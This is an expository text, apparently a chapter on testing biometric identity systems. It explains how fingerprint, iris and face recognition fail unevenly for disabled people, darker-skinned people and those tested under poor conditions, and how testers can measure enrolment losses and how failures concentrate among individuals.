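Some failures are temporary or fixable. In a trial by the credit card company Barclaycard, hand cream interfered with the fingerprint readers, but a customer can wash it off. Glare or a bad angle may be gone at the next attempt. In Cook and colleagues' study of face-capture kiosks, the failed captures came from software that the operator could replace. Other failures recur every day because they arise from the person's body, and trying again with the same sensor does little to help these people.

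Age, manual work and corrosive chemicals wear fingerprints down. A 2002 study by the US General Accounting Office, quoted by LSE, estimated that systems cannot capture the prints of 2 to 5% of people. Gardeners, chefs and labourers often have skin too hard or calloused for a reader, which has serious consequences where people need a fingerprint to collect food, as in India's ration shops. Burns and deep cuts can alter a print. Arthritis and tremor make it hard to place the finger flat and keep it there. In the passport trial, fingerprint enrolment failed most often for participants with physical impairments or learning disabilities. Some participants had fingers too large for the scanner.

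Iris scanners can fail for more reasons. Drooping eyelids can cover too much of the iris, and glaucoma and cataracts can make recognition unreliable. People with nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, may be unable to present a steady image. Many blind people have trouble aligning themselves with a camera that guides users with a mirror or screen. In its 2001 test, NPL had difficulty enrolling a blind person because the system required both eyes.

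Cataract surgery can change the texture of the iris so much that the old record no longer matches, according to a medical study that LSE cites. Surgeons in the UK were performing more than 200,000 of these operations a year. If a patient enrolled before the operation, the failed match counts as a false non-match. A patient who first tries to enrol afterwards and fails is recorded as a failure to enrol, which the false non-match rate does not include.

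Whether such a condition shuts someone out also depends on the equipment. John Daugman, who invented the main iris recognition algorithms, pointed out that a camera with very short exposures and flashed infrared light can freeze the eye movement of nystagmus. He also noted that a motorised camera can find the eye of a person who cannot see the screen. But operators have to buy those cameras for every site, not only the enrolment office.

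This is one reason published estimates of the number of people who cannot use iris recognition disagree widely. BT told MPs that about 1 person in 10,000 had no suitable iris. The General Accounting Office found that about 1 in 200 could not enrol. A company in the industry put the share of people unable to use the technology at under 2%, and the rate in the passport trial's quota sample was 10%. BT's figure described only people's eyes, while the trial measured how people with all sorts of eyes fared with a particular camera, which is the figure an operator needs.

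Medical equipment can also block a sensor. A non-invasive ventilator helps a person breathe by pushing air through a mask, usually over the nose or the nose and mouth. Some people need one only at night, but others depend on it for much of the day and cannot safely take it off for a selfie. In May 2026 Baroness Shawcross-Wolfson, a Conservative peer, asked the British government what assessment it had made of the barriers these people face in face recognition identity checks, and of the effect on disabled people who cannot use services such as banking as a result.

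Replying for the government on 5 June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the rules for digital identity services allow many ways of proving identity, some of which do not involve the face (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2026). Businesses may decide which methods they accept, but they must consider their duties under the Equality Act 2010. She said that "other identity checking routes" are available to users who have difficulty with face recognition.

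The answer contains no assessment of the barriers or their effect, and no estimate of how many people they affect. Another route is valuable if the bank offers one and the customer can use it. But a customer who gives up on the selfie and travels to a branch may not appear in the supplier's error rates, so the bank could report excellent figures without knowing how often this happens. *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025* (2025), from OfDIA, the government office that promotes these services, says they should be "inclusive and accessible for anyone who chooses to use them". Checking whether they are would require counting the people who tried to use them and could not.

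### Recording who is missing

A tester can keep that count by listing, for each group of users, the people lost at recruitment, at enrolment and at capture.

To make the recruitment list, the tester compares the people who will have to use the system with those who took part. The list should include groups that nobody invited, people who declined, and anyone the organisers screened out. For the passport trial, it would record the 250 missing disabled participants and that everyone was a volunteer. In that trial, 55% of the Black and minority ethnic participants agreed that biometrics infringe civil liberties, so *Heated debate on ID cards in the UK* (2005), from the digital rights group EDRi, goes too far in calling the participants "ID enthusiasts". But the trial still missed people who objected strongly enough to stay away.

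The denominator for the enrolment failure rate is everyone who came to enrol, including those who gave up. The tester should record why each person failed, because the remedies differ. Someone without fingers needs another way to prove identity, while someone with dry skin may only need a better scanner. Some fingerprint enrolments in the passport trial failed because the system falsely matched the newcomer to a person already on record, which better capture would not have prevented. Enrolment time is also worth recording. It averaged 9 minutes 43 seconds for disabled participants and 7 minutes 56 seconds for the quota sample, so a busy office that allows eight minutes each would fail to enrol some people whom the trial enrolled.

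The capture list also gives reasons, and covers people who were enrolled but gave no usable sample on the day. The passport trial's published verification rates combine these people with the false non-matches, so a reader cannot tell whether a better camera or a better algorithm would have helped the 52% of disabled participants who failed face verification.

For every group, the report should then give the number of people lost at each of the three stages beside the false non-match rate. The formula turns the enrolment and capture figures into a total rejection rate. It cannot include recruitment losses, because nobody knows how often the system would have rejected the people who were not recruited, but the tester can calculate the limits. For example, if a tenth of future users belong to groups that the test did not recruit, and total rejection among the rest is 3.95%, the true total lies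 between 3.6%, if the system would accept all the missing people, and 13.6%, if it would reject them all. A supplier who reports 3.95% without mentioning the missing people has assumed that the system would reject them at the same rate as everyone else.

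## Testing under the conditions of use

In the 2004 passport trial, face verification failed three times as often for Black participants at one site as at the other, probably because of the lighting. Light, camera height, clothing and other conditions affect everyone who uses a biometric system, but some people have much less margin for error. A tester who photographs people only in good conditions may therefore find almost no difference between two groups whose failure rates will differ widely at a real entrance.

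### How poor conditions widen a gap

Face software relies on cut-offs; a face detector, for example, may need a certain contrast between the eyes and the cheeks to register a face. Suppose the contrast in photographs from a gate averages 100 points for lighter-skinned people and 90 for darker-skinned people. Individual scores follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 10, and the detector fails below 60. Dim light then lowers everyone's score by 20 points. The table gives failures per 100,000 people.

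| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 3 | 135 |
| Dim light | 2,275 | 15,866 |

The dim light lowers both groups' average scores by 20 points, so the averages stay 10 points apart. But the gap in failure rates grows from about 0.1 percentage points to nearly 14, because the darker-skinned group started closer to the cut-off. A test of 500 people in good light would probably record no failures.

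Other conditions also reduce the margin. A camera fixed at one height photographs a tall person's face from below. Glasses reflect lamps and hide part of the eyes, and the brim of a hat puts the forehead in shadow. People in a hurry keep walking, look down at their bags and leave their hats on. Someone with dark skin who wears glasses and is in a hurry may have several of these problems at once.

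### Two kiosks and the same 624 people

The kiosk study by Cook and colleagues measured some of these effects. It used two kiosks meant for busy travel sites, where a camera has to photograph one person after another. The volunteers knew the purpose but none of the technical details. They stood on a floor marker and followed the instructions. Kiosk A ran by itself, while kiosk B had an operator who started the capture and announced when it was over but answered no questions. Each kiosk had to produce one photograph per person that passed its own quality check.

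Kiosk A failed to acquire 2 of the 624 volunteers (0.32%), and kiosk B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). Forty-three people succeeded at A and failed at B, and one did the reverse. Because the same people used both kiosks, differences between volunteers cannot explain the gap. Everyone used A first, so the order may have contributed, but practice at A would more likely have helped people at B.

The failures at kiosk B were very uneven.

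| Trait | Lowest failure to acquire | Highest failure to acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Head covering | 4.6% (without) | 24.1% (with) |
| Measured skin lightness | 0% (one of the lighter bands) | 17.7% (darkest band) |
| Glasses | 3.3% (without) | 15.4% (with) |
| Age | 4.4% (31 to 45) | 11.3% (61 and over) |
| Race | 4.0% (White) | 9.4% (Black) |
| Sex | 4.8% (women) | 9.6% (men) |
| Height | 5.7% (shortest third) | 9.2% (tallest third) |

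These comparisons overlap. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, for instance, so some of the apparent effect of age may belong to glasses. To separate the traits, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling events that either happen or do not. It works with odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. If 20 people in 100 fail, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The model treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum with one term for each trait:

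log odds of failure = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × skin lightness + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × glasses + *b*₄ × head covering

The variables for glasses and head covering are each 1 if the person wore that item and 0 otherwise. Software finds the coefficients (the *b*s) that best fit the recorded failures.

The researchers started with all seven traits in the table and had a computer remove or restore one at a time, keeping the version with the lowest Bayesian information criterion. This criterion is *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*), where *k* is the number of coefficients, *n* the number of people and *L* the probability of the observed results under the model. With 624 people, each extra coefficient adds about 6.4 to the criterion, so a trait stays in only if it lowers −2 ln(*L*) by more than that. The final model kept skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age but not sex, height or race.

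Terms that add on the logarithmic scale multiply the odds. At kiosk B, glasses multiplied the odds of failure by about 6.8 and a head covering by about 6.7. The coefficients give these failure rates for people of average age.

| | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| No glasses or head covering | 0.45% | 8% |
| Glasses | 3% | 37% |
| Glasses and a head covering | 17% | 80% |

Glasses multiply the odds of failure by the same factor in both columns, yet they add under 3 percentage points for the lightest skin and 29 for the darkest. The last two rows are extrapolations. Only 195 volunteers wore glasses at kiosk B and 79 wore something on their heads, and the researchers did not test whether combining the traits changed their effects. The four traits also leave much unexplained. In 84% of random pairs of one volunteer who failed and one who succeeded, the model assigned the higher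 risk to the one who failed, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Cook and colleagues point out that a sign asking people to take off their glasses and hats would deal with part of the problem. It would not address the effects of skin or age, and some people cover their heads for religious reasons.

### The faulty component

Kiosk B used a face detector from OpenCV, a free software library whose Python version gets more than half a million downloads a day. The detector is a Haar cascade, an old type that finds faces by comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in an image. For example, the area around the eyes is usually darker than the cheeks. Kiosk A used its manufacturer's own detector.

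The researchers suspected the OpenCV detector and tested it without kiosk B. They ran three free detectors on two sets of photographs of the same volunteers, the controlled enrolment photographs and those from kiosk A. They counted a failure when a detector did not draw a box around the eyes, nose and mouth.

| Detector | Failures on enrolment photographs | Failures on kiosk A's photographs |
|---|---|---|
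| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib (another free library) | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The Haar cascade missed 2 faces in the enrolment photographs and 52 in the photographs from kiosk A. The failure rate at kiosk A was 8.36%, close to the 7.05% at kiosk B, and dark skin, glasses and head coverings again increased the risk. A regression on the kiosk A photographs produced the modelled rise in failure rate from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The 24.34% estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 40%.

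The neural network found every face in the same photographs, so they contained enough information for detection. A better detector would have removed most of kiosk B's problem without any change to the lighting. But the experiment does not show which capture condition caused the old detector to fail, because pose, background, glasses, headwear and the pace of the queue all differed at once between the two sets of photographs. The detector also does not seem to explain the age effect at kiosk B, since age dropped out of the regression for the Haar cascade.

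Height affected the failure rate of Dlib's detector more than skin lightness did. The modelled failure rate was 0.02% for the shortest volunteers and 22.80% for the tallest. A tester who compared only racial groups would have missed this difference.

Earlier testing may have missed kiosk B's fault because it used well-controlled photographs. Cook and colleagues suggest that the test group may also have been mostly people with light skin. Buyers seldom ask about face detection, because they think of it as a solved problem.

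### Why skin lightness predicted failure better than race

The researchers measured skin lightness with a handheld instrument at both temples, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Race dropped out of the regressions for kiosk B and both free detectors. A plausible physical reason is that a camera records the light a face reflects, and people who report the same race can have very different skin lightness. Failure to acquire at kiosk B was 9.4% for Black volunteers as a whole but 17.7% for everyone in the darkest band, so reporting by race would have hidden the worst rate inside an average.

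Lightness was also chosen over race partly because of the method. The researchers had grouped people as Black, White or Other because some groups were small. A trait with three categories needs two coefficients, so its penalty is twice that of lightness, which needs only one. Race could still have some effect of its own that a study with 44 failures was too small to detect.

However, larger tests by the same laboratory support preferring lightness to race as a predictor of similarity scores. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) analysed scores from 148 combinations of cameras and matching algorithms, using a different method of choosing traits. The lightness of the face stayed in 61% of their models and race in 6%, and every model that kept race also kept lightness. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) also reports that scores varied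 with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as White.

### Photographs from a failing system

If an operator tested a new detector on photographs that a kiosk like B had already saved, the test would be misleadingly easy, because the photographs would leave out the people the kiosk had failed to capture. Cook and colleagues decided against using kiosk B's photographs in their experiment because the people it had missed were disproportionately dark-skinned.

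Suppose a kiosk serves 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and saves usable photographs of 891 of the first group and 75 of the second. A new detector would fail on 20 of the 25 darker-skinned people without usable photographs and on none of the other 75. Its failure rate for darker-skinned people would be 20% at the kiosk, but a test on the saved photographs would show a rate of zero.

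NIST advises testing algorithms on a system's own images, but this works only if the owner also keeps the images that fail the quality check, where the law allows, and counts the people who left without a photograph. Kiosk A's photographs made a fair test because only two of the 624 volunteers were missing from the set.

### The same faces on different cameras

A better camera can reduce the differences between groups even if the matching algorithm stays the same. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) compared eleven commercial capture systems that the US Department of Homeland Security had tested on the same 363 people. A single commercial algorithm compared the photographs with reference images, so differences between the systems came from the capture stage.

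Darker skin was associated with slower transactions and lower similarity scores between photographs of the same person. Age, sex, height and glasses also mattered, but skin tone had the strongest overall effect. It was also the only trait whose effect on scores varied between systems. The effect was smaller in more accurate systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. However, a lower score affects a user only if it falls below the threshold.

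The department's 2021 test counted successful identifications instead. According to Vemury and Sirotin, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that the median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin, against a target of 95%. A buyer could therefore have avoided most of the difference by choosing one of the best systems.

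Vemury and Sirotin found that many commercial cameras overexposed or underexposed faces or got their colour wrong. The colour charts that technicians use to calibrate cameras may be part of the cause. Facial skin in the laboratory's sample ranged from 23 to 66 on the lightness scale, but the skin-coloured patches on two standard charts start at 36, which leaves the darkest 30% of the range without a reference patch.

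Brighter lighting alone can move the problem to another group. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied police-style photographs of 2,798 White and 5,929 Black women. Same-person scores were lower for the White women, and many of their photographs were overexposed, with patches of nearly white pixels where facial detail should have been. The study then selected pairs of photographs so that brightness differed by the same amount within White pairs as within Black pairs. In the best-matched pairs, the gap between the two groups' scores, relative to the spread of scores, was 46.8% smaller. Leaving out photographs whose brightness values clustered around a single peak reduced the gap by up to 57.6%. Scores improved for both groups.

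Selecting photographs gives weaker evidence than taking new ones under different lighting, because the discarded photographs may have had other faults. But the result fits NIST's 2019 finding that Black people had the fewest false non-matches in police mugshots.

Bad exposure can also help impostors. Wu, Albiero and Krishnapriya (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found more false matches between strangers when both faces were too dark or both too bright. They recommend adjusting the light for each person, which is easier at a staffed desk than at a gate with one fixed lamp.

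### Identity checks on people's own phones

When people verify their identity from home, the operator doesn't choose the camera or the light. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial liveness checks that the suppliers had set to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers photographed 634 paid volunteers with three phone models under three sets of conditions, though only about half of them took part in the first two sets.

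| Conditions | Modelled rejection of genuine users | Products under 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer and checking the picture | 1.4% | 7 of 9 |
| Very dim light, with the same help | 5.4% | 1 of 9 |
| Office-level light, with an app taking the picture automatically | 2.8% | 4 of 9 |

Results varied widely between the products included in these averages. One check rejected almost nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another did badly everywhere, and on two of the three phones it did worse in office light than in dim light. The automatic app may not have caused all of the doubling, because the lamps in that part of the test had a warmer colour and a different angle.

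Howard and colleagues do not break these results down by group, so the results cannot show whether dim light caused more errors for people with darker skin. But if poorer users tend to own particular phones, a fault on those phones will make the check fail more often for poorer users. Howard and colleagues also warn that operators may respond to complaints by loosening the check, which would make fraud easier even in good light.

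The General Services Administration study by Fatima and colleagues came closer to real use. Volunteers did the tasks on their own, outside a laboratory, according to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. The 3,991 people included in the results tried the five products in random order, with most of the branding removed. The researchers gave the products animal names and calculated error bounds for each one's false rejection rate.

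| Product | False rejection rate | Error bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin (above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

The study compared 13 groups, defined by race or ethnicity, sex, age and skin tone. With that many comparisons, at least one group could easily look unusual by chance. If the groups were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

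To allow for this, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew a new sample at random from the original participants, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all. They then recalculated each group's rejection rate and recorded only the largest change from the original rates. After repeating this 1,000 times, they took the 97.5th percentile of the recorded changes as the margin, and added it to and subtracted it from the product's overall rate. A group whose rate falls outside those bounds differs from the overall rate by more than chance would normally produce in any of the groups.

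The method produces few false alarms but can easily miss a real difference. Results for small groups vary most from one sample to the next, which widens the margin for every group. Badger could reject 7% of one group and 22% of another without either rate falling outside its bounds. The researchers describe two products as equitable, and Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* identifies them as Marmot and Badger. It would be more cautious to say that the study did not detect a difference between groups for either product.

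Hedgehog had no group outside its bounds either, which is little comfort when it rejected more than half of all participants.

The pattern across products is more worrying than any single row of the table. For people with the darkest skin, Dingo's rate was above its upper bound, and Fatima and colleagues note that the rates for Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog were close to theirs. The same people tried all five products, so these four high rates are not independent results, but testing each product separately does not account for the pattern.

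The rates could be too high or too low. Participants could not retake a rejected picture, which probably inflated the rates. But the researchers left out everyone who gave up partway through, and acknowledge that these people may have been less comfortable with the technology. If, for example, 400 people had dropped out and Marmot would have rejected half of them, its rate would have been about 14% instead of 10.5%. The researchers also did not report how well the products stopped fraud, and a lenient product rejects fewer genuine users.

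Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) called the results preliminary and reported that a final version, analyzing every step, would follow in 2025. GSA does not appear to have published it. The agency runs Login.gov, which more than 100 million people use to sign in to government websites. Asked about the findings, a spokesperson said the service's supplier used one of the best algorithms in NIST's tests, but those tests cover only the matching step.

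Combining components makes high pass rates hard to reach. In Department of Homeland Security tests, only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations passed at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

Some products work well on ordinary phones. According to Biometric Update, one company reported a false non-match rate below 0.08% in the department's later Remote Identity Validation Rally, while three others had rates above 50% on the same test. But the first company's figure is not a false rejection rate for a whole identity check.

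### Choosing the test conditions

A tester should begin at the intended site with a light meter and a tape measure, watch how people behave there, and then look for conditions that interact with people's bodies, belongings or habits. Sirotin and Vemury connect skin lightness with illumination and the camera's exposure range, height with distance and the angle of the face, and glasses with hidden eyes.

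| Condition | People likely to have most trouble | What to include in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Those with very dark or very pale skin | The dimmest and brightest hours, and a window behind the user |
| Camera position | Very tall or short people, wheelchair users | The mounting height and floor marker planned for the site |
| Clothing | People who wear glasses or head coverings | Volunteers dressed as they arrived |
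| Hurry | People who move slowly or need instructions repeated | A queue, luggage and the real time limit |
| Phone | Owners of old or cheap models | The phones that users own |

Testing every combination would take too many volunteers. But the kiosk model suggests that the worst failures occur where several difficulties coincide, so at least one part of the test should combine difficulties, such as dim light and glasses. If possible, the same volunteers should go through all the conditions, so that differences between people don't distort the comparison, and the order of the conditions should vary.

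Testers should also report results separately for each condition. Howard and colleagues modelled rejection rates of 1.4% in office light and 5.4% in a dark room. If 80% of a bank's customers verify themselves in office light and 20% in a dark room, the average rejection rate is 0.8 × 1.4% + 0.2 × 5.4%, or 2.2%. But customers who work all day and can only apply late at night, in a dark room, would be rejected 5.4% of the time.

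Enrolment also needs to match the conditions of use. Sirotin and Vemury found that men tended to score higher than women when the reference photographs came from earlier days. With same-day references, fewer than half as many models showed the effect. Sirotin and Vemury suspect that women's appearance changes more over time. A tester who enrols people in the morning and verifies them in the afternoon could miss a difference that will affect users a week later.

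Software that scores image quality cannot replace testing the system on people. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency have all found that poor scores do not always predict matching failures. Newer algorithms can match many photographs that an older quality check would reject.

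A new software release may require another expensive scenario evaluation, and a tester can't repeat the first one exactly. Saving the photographs helps because a supplier could run the new version on the same images. Howard and colleagues ran all nine liveness checks on one set of images. Saved photographs can't be used to test a new camera, or checks that ask the user to blink or turn their head.

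Volunteers are also unusually cooperative. Cook and colleagues asked theirs to follow every instruction, and none were rushing to catch a flight. Real travellers may ignore the floor marker or walk off before the camera has finished, which would push failures above the test figure. Kiosk A's 0.32% also came from people who stopped on a marker indoors, so a stadium using the same kiosk at an outdoor entrance for evening matches would need a new test.

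## Measuring how failures are spread across individuals

Suppose two groups of 1,000 employees each use a face recognition gate once a day for 20 working days a month, and the false rejection rate is 5% in both groups, or 1,000 rejections in 20,000 visits. In the first group, every employee has a 5% chance of rejection at each visit. In the second, the gate rejects the same 50 employees every day and never rejects the other 950. Employees in the first group are each rejected about once a month on average, while 50 people in the second cannot use the gate at all.

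A test with one visit per person would record about 50 rejections per 1,000 people in either group. Even testing a million people this way would not tell the groups apart, because a tester cannot learn from one visit whether someone who failed would fail again. The tester has to bring the same people back. Most real groups fall between these extremes. Failure concentration is the degree to which a small share of people accounts for most of the failures.

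### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Speech researchers had long called people their systems recognised well "sheep" and people they recognised badly "goats", but had seldom studied the difference systematically. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) tested whether such people exist. The question mattered in practice because, in data from the previous year, choosing a different random set of speakers could change the false match rate ninefold while the rate of missed detections stayed the same.

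"Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves" defines four types of speaker. For each type except sheep, it states a null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference that a statistical test tries to reject.

| Type | How these speakers differ | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | They don't: systems recognise them about as well as expected | None |
| Goats | Their recordings often score badly against their own record | Same-person scores do not depend on who the person is |
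| Lambs | Strangers often score well against their record | Scores between strangers do not depend on whose record it is |
| Wolves | They often score well against strangers' records | Scores between strangers do not depend on who is speaking |

The recordings were telephone calls from NIST's 1998 speaker recognition evaluation. The researchers used only 30-second recordings of women. Because handsets change how a voice sounds, they kept only calls apparently made on phones with the same type of microphone, and only those from a different number than the one used for enrolment. That left 535 same-person comparisons from 154 women. The official evaluation had compared each recording with only ten records, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran its system again on every possible pairing, which gave 399,462 comparisons between different speakers.

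The researchers looked for goats by calculating each woman's average score against her own record, and the range that should contain 95% of these averages if all speakers were alike. They classed women whose averages fell below this range as goats. They then applied two tests to the 39 women with at least five recordings. The F-test checks whether people's averages differ more than the variation within each person's scores would explain. The Kruskal-Wallis test uses ranks instead of scores, so it does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. For lambs and wolves they added the Durbin test, which also uses ranks and accounts for every score depending on both a speaker and a record.

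All the tests rejected the null hypotheses at the 1% level. Women who ranked high as lambs also tended slightly to rank high as wolves (a correlation of 0.26), but being a goat was unrelated to either.

The researchers ranked the 39 women from most to least goat-like and set the threshold so that the system missed 1% of genuine speakers and accepted 10% of impostors. The most goat-like quarter produced 75% of the missed detections.

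That percentage is based on very few misses. One per cent of all 535 same-person comparisons is about five misses, and the 39 women had only some of those comparisons, so the finding could amount to three misses out of four. The researchers also used the same recordings to rank the women and to count their misses, so a single noisy call could lower a woman's average enough to put her among the goats and also add to the goats' misses. The tests for differences between speakers are more convincing because they use every score, including those well above the threshold.

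Doddington and colleagues found evidence that speakers are not all alike, but cautioned that this does not prove that separate types exist. They thought it more likely that speakers lie on a continuum. They also warned that the differences might come from the telephone rather than the voice. A woman who always calls from the same poor handset will look like a goat, even if a system would recognise her easily on another phone.

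### Do the same people keep failing?

Yager and Dunstone later extended the idea to other biometrics under the name "biometric menagerie", and added four types based on how well a person matches both their own record and other people's. Lo's *Seeing the trees in the forest* defines doves as the people in the best quarter on both measures and worms as those in the worst quarter on both. Phantoms match nobody well, including themselves, and chameleons match everybody well.

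These definitions are relative, so a quarter of people always rank worst on each measure. If the two measures were unrelated, about 6% of people (a quarter of a quarter) would be classed as worms even in a system that never made an error.

The group a person belongs to also changes with the method. Lo compared 60 men on four measurements of their vocal resonances, and 12 of them were doves on one measurement and worms on another. Paone and Flynn (2011), in *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, ran three iris recognition algorithms on the same images. A third of the people were weak users under only one of the three, and a quarter were classed as weak for one eye but not the other. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, found that the groups also change with an iris system's settings, and argued that membership is a matter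 of degree. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) reports that the scores from comparing a person's face with strangers' faces also change with pose, blur and noise.

Some people stay hard to recognize across algorithms. *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems* (Harrington, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 men on systems ranging from an early-2000s technique to recent neural networks. The men's ranking largely persisted from each generation to the next, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.80. The best system perfectly separated 38 of the men from everyone else.

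But all four systems processed the same recordings. Eight of the ten remaining men had one problem recording out of three, which differed in ways such as background noise or a raised voice. Their other two recordings matched each other much better. A bad recording can make a man look difficult to every system, so agreement between systems is weak evidence that the difficulty lies in his voice.

The same problem affects *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025), which followed 276 children and found that 164 failed pairs of images came from only 26 of them (9.4%). The failures are much less concentrated than these figures suggest, because one blurred picture could produce four failed pairs. The researchers aimed to take four pictures of each eye per session, and compared every later picture with all the pictures of that eye from the child's first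 session. At four failures per bad picture, 41 bad pictures would account for all 164 failures and, if scattered at random, would affect about 38 children. The actual number was 26, so some children probably were harder to photograph. But children who failed at one session often succeeded at a later one, and most failures affected only one of the two algorithms.

The most direct evidence against fixed types comes from fingerprints. Several American reports had said that about 2% of people could not give usable prints. Hicklin, Watson and Ulery (2005), in *The Myth of Goats*, traced the claim to evidence that 2% of the *prints* in an immigration database were too poor to match, which is weak evidence of how many people have poor fingers. They took ten sets of index fingerprints from each of 6,000 travellers to the United States and compared each finger's prints with one another. They counted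 a comparison as hard if it would fail even at a threshold lenient enough to accept 1 in 100 strangers.

About 6% of the 6,000 travellers had at least one hard comparison for a given finger. At most 18 had hard comparisons a quarter of the time, at most two had them most of the time, and nobody had them every time. Hicklin and colleagues conclude that the cause is usually a poor print rather than the finger itself. But the travellers had all crossed the border at least ten times in six months and were mainly flight crews and business travellers. The researchers warn that manual workers and elderly people would have more trouble.

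Harvey (2019), in *Biometric quality and its impact on template ageing*, studied a group with more older people and found much stronger evidence of lasting difficulty. His 358 volunteers enrolled 879 fingers and returned over seven years to use a range of scanners. With the threshold set so that 5% of same-finger comparisons failed, 29 fingers, belonging to 21 people, produced half of the failures. The worst finger failed 76% of the time. All but one of the 29 were among the worst on more than one scanner, which is hard to explain by a few bad images.

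Of the 29 fingers, 28 belonged to people born by 1970, and 23 belonged to women. But those 28 were about 5% of the fingers the older people had enrolled. A higher average failure rate for older users would therefore describe hardly any of them well, because most would have little trouble and a few would fail constantly.

Both fingerprint studies found that some people are harder to match than others, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Harvey used a threshold strict enough to produce many failures, while Hicklin and colleagues used one so lenient that fewer than 1% of comparisons failed. Whether hard-to-match people are matched successfully depends on the threshold, the scanner and how carefully each print is taken.

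### Working out the concentration

A tester can measure how concentrated failures are among individuals by having the same people make several visits, preferably on different days. Attempts made in one afternoon share the same light, dry skin and perhaps a cold, so they can make a temporary problem look permanent. Each visit should count once, however many image comparisons it produces. Otherwise, a single bad picture will count as several failures, as it did in the iris study.

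Suppose 20 people each visit five times and 10 of the 100 visits fail. Each person's five visits form ten pairs, and the last column counts the pairs in which both visits failed.

| Failures in five visits | People | Total failures | Pairs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 11 |

The simplest measure is the share of failures that come from the tenth of people with the most failures. Here that tenth is two people, who account for seven of the ten failures, or 70%.

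Within-person correlation, written ρ, uses everyone's results. It is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one failure by a person predicts another by the same person:

ρ = (*s* − *p*²) ÷ (*p* − *p*²)

Here *p* is the overall failure rate and *s* is the share of pairs in which both visits failed. In the example, *p* is 10% and *s* is 11 out of 200, or 5.5%. If failures were unrelated, only 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1) would contain two failures. So ρ is (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ (0.1 − 0.01), which is 0.5. Someone who fails on one visit has a 55% chance of failing on another, compared with 10% for a person picked at random.

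Almost all of that correlation comes from the participant who failed five times. Without that person, ρ drops from 0.5 to about 0.05. A small test can easily include one such person too many or none at all, so ρ affects how many people a tester needs as well as how much a second attempt helps.

Hicklin and colleagues' data allow the same calculation for 6,000 people, but for poor-quality prints rather than failed matches. Just under 3% of right index prints were poor, and 86% of the travellers had none in ten prints. The full distribution gives a ρ of about 0.24, so if one of a traveller's prints was poor, another print of the same finger had about a 26% chance of being poor too. The ρ for failed matches could be quite different, because the algorithms matched many of the poor prints without difficulty.

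To describe a whole population, statisticians often assume that each person has a personal failure rate, the chance of failing on any one visit, and that these rates follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

mean failure rate = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

ρ = 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)

For a mean of 5% and a ρ of 0.2, the second equation gives *a* + *b* = 4, and the first then gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 3.8. The next table shows what different values of ρ imply with the average failure rate fixed at 5%. The top and bottom rows are the two groups of employees at the gate, which are limiting cases of the beta distribution.

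| ρ | People with no failures in ten visits | Failures from the worst tenth of people | People who fail more often than they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 59% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 89% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 5% |

As ρ rises, more people have no trouble with the system, but more people also effectively cannot use it. Satisfaction survey scores could therefore improve even as the system became unusable for a larger minority.

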